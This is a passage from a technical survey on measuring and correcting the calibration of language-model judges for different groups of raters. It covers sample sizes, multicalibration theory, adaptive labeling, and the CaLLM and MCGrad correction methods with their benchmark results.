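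Pandita and colleagues resampled DICES in two ways. The first method drew a new set of raters for each conversation, and the second drew one set and kept it for all the conversations. The second is more realistic, because the same people rated every conversation in DICES. One of their metrics was the average absolute difference between a model's label distribution and the human one on each conversation, which is close to DistCE. For this metric, 1,000 ratings were enough under both methods, but the best design changed from 25 conversations with 40 raters each under the first method to 10 conversations with 100 raters each under the second. They tried no more than 100 raters per conversation, so the best number may be higher.

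Following raters across conversations raises the number needed because, as with the small pool that rated the rules of thumb, adding items doesn't average out a rater's habits. If the same 40 people rate everything, a strict rater is strict 25 times. Leaving aside differences between conversations, the error in the average rate from *K* raters who each rate *N* conversations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_r^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}}$$

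where σ_r² is the variance between raters and σ_e² is the remaining variance of a single rating. With variances of 0.04 and 0.18, which are plausible for DICES, 40 raters give an error of 0.034 and 100 raters give 0.024, although both designs use 1,000 ratings. With a different person for every rating, the error would be 0.015.

The best number of raters per item depends on the metric. When Pandita and colleagues compared majority labels, 40 raters per conversation remained best under both methods, but the test needed 5,000 ratings. On the toxicity dataset that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning, one rater per comment was best for majority labels. For label distributions, the best number rose from 9 to 20 when the resampling kept batches of comments together with the people who had rated them.

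Pandita and colleagues leave demographic groups to future work. Because a calibration check pools conversations, it needs enough different people in each group, but not 100 raters from each group on every conversation. Homan and colleagues recommend that researchers with limited money recruit more people per item and have each person rate fewer items. If each person had rated only 20 conversations, the 36,400 ratings in DICES-350 could have come from 1,820 people, or about 61 in each of the 30 cells instead of 3.5. By the formula above, the error in a cell's average rate would fall from about 0.11 to 0.03. Recruiting that many people costs more, and 20 ratings measure each person's strictness much less precisely than 350 do.

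## How many verdicts a per-group check needs

The number of verdicts an auditor needs depends on whether the goal is to check a finished judge or to learn a multicalibrated one, which means using verdicts to build it. A check estimates how far the judge's probabilities are from a group's verdict rates, and the number of verdicts it needs follows from ordinary survey arithmetic. Theorists settled the number needed for learning only in 2026.

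### Checking one group

To estimate a verdict rate *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, an auditor needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p\,(1-p)}{e^2}$$

independent verdicts. For a rate near 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, that is 385. Ten probability bands take 3,850 verdicts from each group. This is slightly cautious because rates near 0 or 1 vary less from sample to sample. A band around 0.05 needs only 73 verdicts, and ten evenly spaced bands need about 2,600 in total. An auditor can get by with the lower total by running the judge first and then choosing the right number of cases from each band.

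Checking a small intersection requires a very large sample only if the auditor finds its members by chance. If 2% of a randomly recruited pool belongs to an intersection, the auditor must collect 192,500 verdicts to get 3,850 from it. Recruiting its members directly avoids most of that work. The 126,716 Reddit verdicts that Hou and colleagues assembled would include about 2,500 from a 2% intersection, or 250 per band, which gives a margin of 0.06 at best.

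With 385 verdicts, the margin of error is 0.05, but a true gap of exactly 0.05 will be statistically significant only half the time. To detect that gap 80% of the time, the auditor needs about 785 verdicts.

### Repeated raters

These figures assume that every verdict is independent, but most datasets contain many verdicts from each person. If each rater gives *m* verdicts and any two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the auditor needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many verdicts. With 50 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 5.9, so one band takes about 2,270 verdicts from 46 people instead of 385 verdicts. At this correlation, one person's verdicts count for at most ten independent ones, however many they give, so the auditor needs at least 39 people.

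The factor depends on how many of a rater's verdicts go into the same average. If each person's 50 verdicts are spread evenly over ten bands, each band gets five of them and the factor falls to 1.4. Each band then needs about 540 verdicts from 108 people, and the same people can serve all ten bands. But the errors in different bands are no longer independent. If the raters happen to be strict, the judge will seem to understate condemnation in every band.

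The variances assumed earlier for the chatbot safety ratings in DICES-350 imply a correlation of about 0.18 between ratings by the same person. The 36,400 ratings are therefore worth only about 565 independent ones for estimating an overall rate. An average cell of 3.5 people has 1,225 ratings, worth about 19 independent ones.

The same problem arises with cases if the conclusion is meant to cover cases outside the sample. A thousand verdicts on two dilemmas can give precise estimates of the verdict rates for those two, but they provide little information about the average rate across all the dilemmas to which the judge would assign 0.70.

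### Noise that looks like miscalibration

ECE adds up absolute gaps, so chance errors in different bands can't cancel. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated and a band near 0.5 contains *n* independent verdicts. The average gap between the stated probability and the observed rate is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}.$$

With 30 verdicts, that is 0.07. The table shows the average ECE of a perfectly calibrated judge whose verdicts are spread evenly over ten bands from 0 to 1.

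| Verdicts from the group | Verdicts per band | Average ECE of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 0.058 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.018 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 0.006 |

A perfectly calibrated judge will thus seem ten times worse for a group with 1% as many verdicts. This noise alone could explain an audit that finds the highest ECE in the smallest groups. Doubling the number of bands multiplies the noise by about 1.4. Using fewer bands reduces the noise but lets errors within each band cancel out.

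An auditor can avoid mistaking noise for miscalibration by simulating a perfectly calibrated judge. The auditor replaces each verdict with a random draw from the judge's stated probability, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. A group's real ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it exceeds nearly all the simulated values. If the same people rate several cases, the simulation also has to give each simulated person a consistent tendency towards strictness or leniency, or it will understate the noise.

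### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests 50 groups at the usual 5% level should expect 2.5 false alarms even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests uses a 0.1% level. Testing ten bands in each group makes 500 tests and lowers the level to 0.01%.

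| Aim, for one band near 0.5 | Independent verdicts |
|---|---|
| Margin of 0.05, one test | 385 |
| Same margin, 50 tests | 1,083 |
| Same margin, 500 tests | 1,514 |
| 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.05, 500 tests | 2,240 |

The number of verdicts needed grows slowly with the number of tests. Going from one test to 500 requires about four times as many. But with random recruitment, that raises the total for a 2% intersection from 192,500 verdicts to 757,000. The correction for multiple tests is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because a chance error among women probably shows up among older women too.

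An auditor may only need to know whether the judge fails any group. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests the hypothesis that a model performs well enough in every subgroup above a minimum size, without having to identify the worst subgroup or estimate how badly the model does there. The auditor can also choose new samples based on earlier results, whereas previous work on such questions fixed the sampling plan in advance. "Anytime-valid" means that the guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds no matter when the auditor stops. However, a developer can't learn from a single pass or fail which group's probabilities to correct.

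### The Kuiper statistic and its weights

Guy and colleagues propose a metric that puts all the groups on one scale. It applies the Kuiper statistic, which doesn't require sorting probabilities into bands, to each group's running total of outcome minus stated probability. The statistic is the largest net error over any unbroken range of stated probabilities, divided by the number of judgements in the group.

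Recall the judge that gave women a 0.20 chance of condemning half of the cases and 0.80 for the other half, when the true rates were 0.40 and 0.60. The running total climbs to 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 at the halfway point and then falls back to zero. The Kuiper statistic is therefore 0.10, although the overall average is right. (The ECE is 0.20, because it counts both halves.)

If the judge is perfectly calibrated, the running total is a random walk with no drift. The standard deviation of its endpoint for group *k* is

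$$\sigma_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sqrt{\sum_{j} S_j(1-S_j)}$$

where the *S_j* are the stated probabilities and *n_k* is the number of verdicts. Chance alone produces a Kuiper statistic of at most about 1.6 σ*_k* on average. For 300 verdicts near 0.5, that is 0.046. The auditor can compute this noise level directly, and it doesn't depend on a choice of bands.

The full metric is the largest weighted Kuiper statistic among all the groups:

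$$M = \max_k\; D_k\,\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_k}$$

Here *D_k* is the Kuiper statistic for group *k*, and group 0 is the whole population. If the stated probabilities are similar across groups, the weight σ₀/σ*_k* is the square root of the group's share of the verdicts. This weighting follows the tolerance that Haghtalab and colleagues use for small groups.

Guy and colleagues tested whether the weights matter by removing them and taking the largest plain Kuiper statistic instead. In one test, a model predicted which of 134,094 Californian households owned a tablet computer. The researchers generated about 1,000 subgroups of at least ten households each by repeatedly splitting the data on randomly chosen features. They then recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, which replaces its scores with values from a fitted curve that never decreases.

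| Metric | Before recalibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiper statistic, all households | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| Weighted maximum over subgroups | 0.057 | 0.017 |
| Unweighted maximum over subgroups | 0.41 | 0.53 |

Recalibration made the model worse by the unweighted metric. Guy and colleagues attribute this to noise from the smallest subgroups. In the subgroup with the largest value, chance alone would give about 0.20 before recalibration and 0.19 after. The 0.53 is almost three times the expected noise, so some of it may be real error, but picking the largest of 1,000 values also inflates it. The unweighted metric was similarly high in all 72 combinations of model, recalibration method and prediction task, so it couldn't distinguish good models from bad ones.

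The weights solve this problem by counting errors in small groups less. In the 80/20 example, the minority's error of 0.40 is multiplied by √0.2 and counts as 0.18, while the majority's error of 0.10 counts as 0.09, so the minority's error is still the larger. If the minority made up only 2% of the verdicts, its error of 0.40 would count as 0.057, and an error of 0.06 for the whole population would hide it completely. Guy and colleagues acknowledge this effect and defend it, arguing that developers usually fix large problems first.

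That is reasonable for a single figure that tracks a developer's progress, but less so for deciding whether a judge is acceptable for a particular minority. There, the auditor should report *D_k* and its noise level for each group separately. The formula for σ*_k* assumes independent verdicts. With 50 verdicts per rater and a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts from the same rater, the true standard deviation of the endpoint is about 2.4 times what the formula gives, and an auditor who ignores this will mistake strict raters for a miscalibrated judge.

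### Learning a multicalibrated judge

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many samples a learner needs in the worst case. A group's error is its ECE times its share of the data, and ε is the largest error allowed in any group. If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the learner needs about 1/ε³ samples, compared with about 1/ε² for calibration on the population as a whole.

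Overall calibration requires few verdicts because a judge can achieve it by outputting the average verdict rate for every case, which means estimating only one number. This strategy fails when the judge must be calibrated within each group in a suitable collection.

At ε = 0.05, the two expressions give 400 and 8,000. These aren't real sample sizes, because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, but they do show how the required number of samples grows. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples for overall calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration.

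The table compares this with other guarantees, using the conversions to ECE in the 2026 papers. These guarantees are mathematical results and don't show how many verdicts each algorithm would need in practice.

| Guarantee | Samples | At ε = 0.05, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Overall calibration | 1/ε² | 400 |
| Multicalibration, 2026 rate | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |
| Multicalibration, online methods from 2022 | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
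| Multicalibration, the 2018 algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |

The 1/ε³ rate follows from a new lower bound and a 2025 algorithm that processes verdicts one at a time. With *K* bands and *T* verdicts, rounding probabilities to the bands adds an error of about 1/*K*, and noise adds about √(*K*/*T*). With 8,000 verdicts and 20 bands, each error is about 0.05. Using more bands would reduce the rounding error but increase the error from noise.

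### Why no method can do better

The lower bound rests on a family of artificial problems that are hard for any learner. In terms of moral verdicts, one of these problems has *m* equally common kinds of case, where *m* is roughly 1/ε, and the verdict rate rises from each kind to the next like a staircase. Each step is higher or lower than a regular step would be by around 1/*m*, and the pattern of high and low steps encodes a hidden message.

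The groups are chosen to approximate any set of the form "the first *i* kinds of case". Suppose the judge states 0.50 for several neighbouring kinds. That figure is too high for the earlier kinds, whose true rates are lower, and too low for the later ones, so the errors may cancel over all cases. Within the set of earlier kinds, though, the errors are all overestimates and can't cancel. To be calibrated on all the groups, the judge must therefore be close to the true rate on almost every kind of case, which makes its predictions accurate enough for someone to read the hidden message from them.

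Telling apart two rates that differ by 1/*m* takes about *m*² verdicts, so doing this for *m* kinds takes about *m*³, or 1/ε³. The actual proof uses error-correcting codes to keep the possible messages far apart and to make the number of groups grow only as a power of log(1/ε).

This bound doesn't apply to a fixed list of groups. A list of *k* groups divides the inputs into at most 2^*k* cells according to which groups they belong to. A learner can estimate the average verdict rate in each cell with about 2^*k*/ε² samples in total, although the resulting judge ignores the case it is judging. At ε = 0.05, three groups require 8 × 400 = 3,200 samples, which is less than 8,000, but five groups require 12,800. Real traits often produce fewer cells because some are mutually exclusive. For example, two genders, five racial groups and three age bands make ten groups but only 30 cells.

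### Refinements since the theorem

The algorithm behind the 1/ε³ rate produces a randomized judge, which may give different probabilities for the same case. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that a judge with fixed answers can achieve the same rate. The best earlier guarantee for such a judge required about 1/ε⁶ verdicts.

Fixing a judge's random choices permanently can ruin its calibration. Suppose there are two equally common cases, one that nobody condemns and one that everybody condemns. For the first, the judge states a probability of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 the rest of the time. For the second, it does the reverse. The condemned case then accounts for one third of the 1/3 statements and two thirds of the 2/3 statements, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. But if each case keeps one of these two numbers permanently,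 the ECE is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth use repeated observations of a case to narrow the range of probabilities the judge may give it. This leaves almost no randomness for common cases, and fixing the choice for a rare case adds little calibration error.

They also show that adding groups requires few extra samples. Their algorithm needs about (1/ε + log *k*)/ε² samples for *k* groups. At ε = 0.05, it needs about 9,600 samples for 50 groups and 10,800 for 1,000, again ignoring constants. By this measure, adding groups requires far fewer extra samples than increasing accuracy.

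If there are too many groups to list, a learner has to search for the problem groups. Okoroafor proves that an algorithm that can reach the groups only through such a search needs about *d*/ε³ samples, where *d* measures the complexity of the collection of groups and is at least about 1/ε. An algorithm that can go through the whole collection needs 1/ε³ + *d*/ε². With *d* = 20 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give 160,000 and 16,000 samples. Okoroafor also shows that checking can take about as much data as learning. If a judge states around 1/ε different values, estimating its multicalibration error also takes 1/ε³ + *d*/ε² samples.

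A weaker guarantee needs fewer samples. In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study judges that are calibrated overall and have the right average in every group. For a moderate number of groups, a randomized judge needs about 1/ε^2.5 samples, or about 1,800 at ε = 0.05. A judge with fixed answers needs somewhat more than a randomized one, which isn't the case for multicalibration. Either judge could have the right average for women and still overstate how much they agree with one another.

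All of these rates weight a group's error by its share of the data, so at ε = 0.05 they guarantee nothing for an intersection of groups that makes up 2% of the data. To limit that intersection's error to 0.05, the developer would have to set ε to 0.001, and 1/ε³ would be a billion. A developer who knows the group in advance needs far fewer verdicts. They can recruit more of its members to raise its share of the data, and the 3,850 verdicts from the first calculation are then enough to check the judge for that group.

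### Sending human labels where the model errs

A developer with a small budget may prefer to adapt the sample as results come in. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested a method that collects more human labels from groups for which a language model seems less accurate. The method is meant to estimate each group's average rating, not the calibration of a judge.

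The method builds on prediction-powered inference, which uses a few human labels to correct many labels from a model. Suppose a model's ratings imply that a group finds 40% of comments offensive. On the comments that members of the group also rated, the model's figure is 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 32%. Mehrotra and colleagues add an adaptive sampling rule:

1. Collect the first 100 of 200 human labels at random.
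2. Train a second model to predict the language model's squared error from the rater's demographics alone.
3. Collect the remaining labels in three batches, favouring raters for whom the predicted error is high, and update the predictions after each batch.
4. Give each label a weight that compensates for its chance of selection, so that the favoured groups don't distort the estimates.

The main tests used GPT-5.2 with 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings sampled from Pei and Jurgens's collection. Another test used an open-weight model and sarcasm ratings. The table compares adaptive sampling with uniform random sampling, with results averaged over 20 runs and errors in percentage points.

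| Task and hardest group | Sampling | Labels from that group | Error for that group | Average error, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50+ | Uniform | 9.2 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
| | Adaptive | 12.2 | 11.2 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50+ | Uniform | 21.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| | Adaptive | 25.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Sarcasm, Black raters | Uniform | 22.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| | Adaptive | 31.7 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

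(The averages are over three age groups for the first two tasks and over ethnic groups for sarcasm.)

Adaptive sampling helped the hardest group in all three cases but made the average worse. Two of the three improvements were half a point or less, which could be due to chance with 20 runs. The gains over using the model alone were larger. On offensiveness, the model's estimates for people over 50 were off by at least 24 points, so even about 20 human labels helped a lot.

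The loss for other groups probably came more from the compensating weights than from having fewer labels, since unequal weights make an estimate noisier. On offensiveness, raters aged 18 to 34 supplied 85 labels instead of 87, yet their error rose from 2.4 to 7.3 points. Adaptive sampling also collected fewer offensiveness labels from Black raters, 6.8 instead of 9.0, so favouring groups with high predicted error doesn't guarantee more data from minorities.

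The method depends on the model's error differing between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues checked this on the sarcasm data and on two other datasets, one about irony and one about hate speech. They found no significant difference in any of their 21 tests after a Bonferroni correction. They suggest checking the initial random labels for such differences before choosing adaptive sampling, though 100 labels can reveal only very large differences.

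Squared error is also the wrong guide for finding where a judge is miscalibrated, because it includes disagreement within the group. Suppose one group condemns a set of acts at a rate of 0.50 and the judge gives 0.50. The expected squared error is 0.25, even though the judge is exactly right. Another group condemns at a rate of 0.10 and the judge gives 0.30. The expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, so an auditor following the rule would sample the first group about twice as heavily. That makes some sense for estimating averages, since a divided group's rate is harder to estimate. To find miscalibration, the auditor would do better to subtract the disagreement within each group first, which leaves 0 for the first group and 0.04 for the second.

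## Correcting a judge group by group

A developer who finds that a judge is miscalibrated for some group can retrain it or apply a post-hoc correction, which uses human verdicts to adjust the finished judge's probabilities. No published work seems to have done this for a moral judge and groups of raters. The closest work is *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (October 2026), which presents CaLLM, a method for correcting language models that predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. Such judges tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, its greater length, or its having been written by a model from their own family. CaLLM treats each of these biases as miscalibration within a group of comparisons, such as those in which the first answer is longer.

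### How CaLLM works

1. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, and states a probability that a person would prefer the first.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other, which removes much of what the answers have in common, and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. MCGrad, the tree-based method that Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, takes these numbers and the stated probability. It learns from human preferences where the judge is too high or too low.
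4. MCGrad then outputs a corrected probability for each new comparison.

MCGrad fits a series of small decision trees. Each tree divides the comparisons into regions and shifts the probabilities in each region towards the preferences people expressed. Because the judge's stated probability is one of the trees' inputs, a region can combine a group with a probability band, for example "above 0.8, with a much longer first answer". These are the slices the 2018 algorithm corrects, but the trees find them without a list of groups.

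Each shift moves comparisons into other bands, so MCGrad runs again with the corrected probabilities as input. It stops when the log loss (cross-entropy) on held-out data no longer falls. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the judge unchanged. On four large census datasets, MCGrad did best with 20 to 35 rounds.

MCGrad has another rule to limit overconfidence. A tree might group together a few hundred judgements with probabilities near 0.01 where the outcome happened not to occur, and lower all those probabilities to zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) in each region to reach 20 by default, where *p* is the predicted probability. A region needs 80 judgements to meet this requirement if their probabilities are 0.50, but about 2,000 if they are 0.01.

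### The bound on a group's error

The trees see only the compressed numbers, which may not reveal whether a comparison belongs to a given group. The main theorem bounds the group's error anyway. Let *g* be 1 for members of the group and 0 otherwise, and let *B_I* be the event that the judge's probability falls in band *I*. The group's largest error in any band is at most

$$\max_I \frac{\alpha\,\tau_h + \Pr(B_I)\,\bigl[\lambda_I\varphi_I + \psi_I\chi_I\bigr]}{\Pr(g = 1,\ B_I)}.$$

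The terms have the following meanings:

- *h* is a function of the compressed numbers that stands in for the group, and ατ*_h* is the miscalibration that the algorithm may leave on it.
- λ is the size of the judge's error that the compressed numbers can't reveal, and φ is the uncertainty about group membership that remains once they are known.
- ψ is the gap between *h* and the best guess at membership that the numbers allow.
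- χ is the visible error that the available functions can't express, plus a penalty for imperfect multicalibration.

The last four terms appear only in products, so the bound can be small even if the numbers give no information about who belongs to the group, as long as they show where the judge errs. But the bound is weak for rare groups because it divides by the group's share of the data.

If a developer adds group membership as an input, both φ and ψ become zero. The only remaining term is ατ*_g* / Pr(*g* = 1, *B_I*), which more thorough multicalibration can shrink.

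### When accuracy rises

A correction can change which answer the judge favours, so it might make the judge less accurate. Accuracy here is how often the answer that the judge thinks more likely is the one people preferred. It can change only in the set *C* of comparisons whose probability crosses one half. If *f* is the original judge and *f*\* the corrected one, then

$$\text{Acc}(f^*) - \text{Acc}(f) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|2f^*(X) - 1|\cdot \mathbf{1}\{X \in C\}\,\bigr] - 2\alpha(\tau^{\uparrow} + \tau^{\downarrow}).$$

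Suppose the correction moves 10% of comparisons from below one half to 0.60. If 0.60 is right, the new choice is correct in 60% of those comparisons and the old one in 40%. Overall accuracy therefore rises by 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percentage points. The last term subtracts an allowance for the error that remains after correction. The theorem requires the correction to treat the judge's original choices as two of its groups, which MCGrad can do because it has the original probability as an input.

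Accuracy, like agreement scores, can miss improvements in a moral judge's calibration. Lowering a probability of condemnation from 0.95 to 0.75 might remove a large calibration error, but it leaves accuracy unchanged.

### Results on five benchmarks

The researchers used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the main judge and tested CaLLM on prompts they hadn't used to fit it.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | What the label records |
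|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | Which answer is more helpful |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | The choice of the user who wrote the prompt |
| PPE | 10,200 | A user's choice |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | Which answer is correct, checked by hand |
| MT-Bench | 709 | The majority choice of human judges |

The baselines for CaLLM were the raw judge and four earlier methods. BPC queries the judge with the answers in both orders and averages the results. CalibraEval also swaps the order, but then learns a curve that removes the preference for one position. PORTIA interleaves the two answers in a single prompt. LenControl estimates the effect of length and predicts as if both answers were equally long.

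CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of the 14 combinations of benchmark and bias, and the three exceptions were on the two smallest benchmarks. It reduced error relative to the raw judge by a median of 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for model-family bias, compared with 36%, 22% and 31% for the best earlier methods.

However, temperature scaling, which ignores groups and has a single adjustable number, achieves much of this improvement. The table adds its results on the three largest benchmarks. The error is the Kuiper-based metric from the previous section, divided by the fraction of the time people chose the first answer. That fraction should be about half, so an error of 12% is roughly 6 percentage points of probability.

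| Benchmark and bias | Raw judge | Temperature scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM, groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU, position | 12.3% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| PKU, length | 22.5% | 19.8% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| ArenaExpl, position | 16.1% | 6.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| ArenaExpl, length | 16.2% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| ArenaExpl, family | 16.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| PPE, position | 15.0% | 6.4% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
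| PPE, length | 16.1% | 12.1% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| PPE, family | 15.0% | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.6% |

For position and family bias, temperature scaling alone provides 71% to 97% of CaLLM's improvement. The raw judge's errors for these two biases are also identical to two decimals, at 16.11% on ArenaExpl and 15.01% on PPE. This is probably because the metric counts the whole dataset as one of the groups, and the judge's overall miscalibration was larger than its weighted error in any smaller group. Most of the apparent reduction in these biases therefore probably comes from correcting the judge's overall miscalibration.

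For length, by contrast, temperature scaling provides only 16% to 47% of the improvement, and naming the groups cuts the remaining error by 43% to 49%. This is the study's best evidence that correcting within groups can fix errors that a single curve misses.

Naming the groups lowered the error in all 14 combinations with the main judge. With Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, position error on MT-Bench rose from 11.8% to 12.0%. With embeddings from a separate small model, naming the groups raised the error for family on two benchmarks. All these changes were within the margin of error.

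The paper also reports no strong evidence of miscalibration after correction in 12 of 14 combinations. This test is lenient because evidence counts as strong only when the p-value is below about 0.00001. The uncorrected judge also passed it in five combinations, including all three on MT-Bench, where each test fold has only about 140 comparisons.

CaLLM raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average over the raw judge, with the largest gain on RewardBench, from 86% to 93%. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, raised it by about 1.4 points. CaLLM's larger gain may not come only from removing bias, because its trees also take a summary of the answers' content as input and can learn directly from it what people prefer. Training the same trees without the judge's probability would show how much of the gain depends on the judge, but the study did not include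 this control.

### From groups of answers to groups of raters

Position, length and model family are features of the answers being compared, so CaLLM's groups correspond to case groups. Applied unchanged to a moral judge, CaLLM could correct a tendency to overstate condemnation in long posts or posts about money. It couldn't close a gap between women and men who judge the same posts, because its input doesn't include information about the rater.

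The theorem shows how large the remaining error is. Treat each input as a pair of a case and a rater, as before, but let the compressed numbers describe only the case. Suppose the same mix of raters judges every case, a group makes up a share *w* of them, and its verdict rate differs from everyone else's by *d*. The numbers then reveal nothing about membership, so φ is √(*w*(1 − *w*)). If the judge states the pooled rate, λ is *d* × √(*w*(1 − *w*)). Ignoring the other terms, the bound becomes

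$$\frac{\lambda\varphi}{w} = \frac{d\,w(1-w)}{w} = (1-w)\,d.$$

This is the same error found earlier for a judge that states the pooled rate. In the 80/20 example, *d* is 0.50, λ is 0.20 and φ is 0.40. The product of λ and φ is 0.08, and dividing it by the minority's share of 0.20 gives an error of 0.40.

More verdicts or a better embedding of the case can't remove this error, for the same reason that one number can't fit two groups that disagree. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* proves that the error is unavoidable in general by constructing a judge that is perfectly calibrated overall but wrong about a group that can't be identified from the correction's input.

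If people choose which cases to judge, the text of a case can provide some information about who is rating it. If women comment more often on posts about weddings, a correction may move the probabilities on those posts towards women's verdicts. That makes the judge more accurate for the typical commenter on a wedding post, but it still gives the same probability for men and women who comment on the same post.

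### Naming the rater

To correct a judge group by group, a developer can add rater traits such as age and gender to the input. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) note in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that groups can depend on information about the user, as long as the system has it when it makes a prediction. A moral judge doesn't need a real person's traits, because a developer can set them to "woman, over 60", get the corrected probability for that group, and do the same for any other group.

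The correction would need training data that link each verdict to the traits of the person who gave it. Majority labels like those in MT-Bench are unsuitable because they hide the disagreement between groups. Hou and colleagues assembled verdicts of the right kind, labeled with the commenter's gender and age, and these outnumber the comparisons in any of CaLLM's benchmarks.

CaLLM kept all comparisons with the same prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. A moral version should do this for raters as well as cases. Otherwise the trees could learn that one 63-year-old woman in the data is strict, and this would look like knowledge about women over 60 in the test results.

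MCGrad's default settings require at least 160 training examples in every region, so a small intersection with 2% of the verdicts can't get its own region until there are 8,000 verdicts in total. Correcting it separately in each of ten bands would take at least 80,000 verdicts.

The stopping rule also uses only the overall loss. Fixing an error of 0.40 for 1% of raters lowers the mean squared error across all raters by 0.0016, which sampling noise in the held-out data could easily hide. A developer who wants to protect a particular minority should therefore check that group's held-out loss separately.

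### How often simple corrections are enough

Two 2024 studies had already found that multicalibration often adds little to a simple correction. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two language and two image datasets. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "seniors", and measured calibration in the group where it was worst.

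On tabular data, multicalibration didn't improve on ordinary training for simple neural networks. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration, with no settings to tune. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and could overfit badly. They helped most with models that started out poorly calibrated and with large vision and language models, where more data were available. ("Large" then meant up to 90 million parameters, which is tiny today.)

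A language model used as a moral judge may well start out poorly calibrated, so there is reason to expect some benefit from correcting it group by group. But the earlier result by Liu and colleagues suggests that a judge trained on individual verdicts, with the rater's traits as input, may need little correction.

Detommaso and colleagues corrected a different kind of probability, a language model's confidence that its answer to a question is correct. Their data had no ready-made groups, so they created them in two ways. They clustered questions with similar embeddings, and they grouped questions by the model's answers to yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a question concerned mathematics.

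They also made three changes to reduce overfitting in an algorithm similar to the 2018 one. Their version corrects everything in a group above or below a threshold, rather than a narrow band, so each estimate uses more data. It fits a two-parameter curve to each slice instead of shifting it by a constant. It stops when the squared error on held-out data stops falling or the next slice is too small.

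The table shows the squared error on three of their six question sets, averaged over four language models from 2022 and 2023. Always guessing 0.50 would give an error of 0.25.

| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.305 | 0.476 | 0.377 |
| One curve for all questions | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.173 |
| Standard multicalibration | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 |
| Modified multicalibration | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

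The changes reduced overfitting, since the standard algorithm did worse than the single curve on all three sets, but the modified version barely beat the single curve. Its advantage was also small within topics. On the ethics questions in MMLU, a set of exam questions, the average squared calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.021 with one curve and to 0.019 with multicalibration.

A single curve works when a model errs in the same direction everywhere, for example by being overconfident on every topic, but it may not be enough for rater groups. In the 80/20 example, the same stated probability is too low for the majority and too high for the minority, so any curve that helps one group hurts the other.

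### MCGrad at Meta

MCGrad is the largest practical test of multicalibration so far. Meta uses it to correct hundreds of models, at more than a million predictions per second. It can run at that scale partly because it is fast. In a test with 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5,000 for an implementation of the 2018 algorithm.

Tax and colleagues ran 27 A/B tests that split live traffic between a model corrected with MCGrad and the existing version with Platt scaling. The MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 tests and replaced the existing model. They also evaluated MCGrad offline on 120 other models, and on 65 in a later period. ECE fell for 86% of models in each period, with median reductions of 54% and 58%.

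In the least successful tenth of models, ECE rose by at least 8% in the first period and 26% in the second. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and traced most of the problems to engineers' mistakes in setting up the data, such as using training and test sets from different populations. Someone auditing a moral judge could make the same mistake by fitting a correction to Reddit commenters' judgments and testing it on a sample of the public.

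Tax and colleagues see their results as contradicting Hansen and colleagues, who found that simple methods were competitive and that improving calibration within groups might reduce accuracy. But Tax and colleagues measured errors within groups only on 11 public datasets, where MCGrad corrected a logistic regression. Their production results cover only overall performance. MCGrad uses boosted trees, which can find patterns that a logistic regression misses, so some of the gain may come from using a better model.

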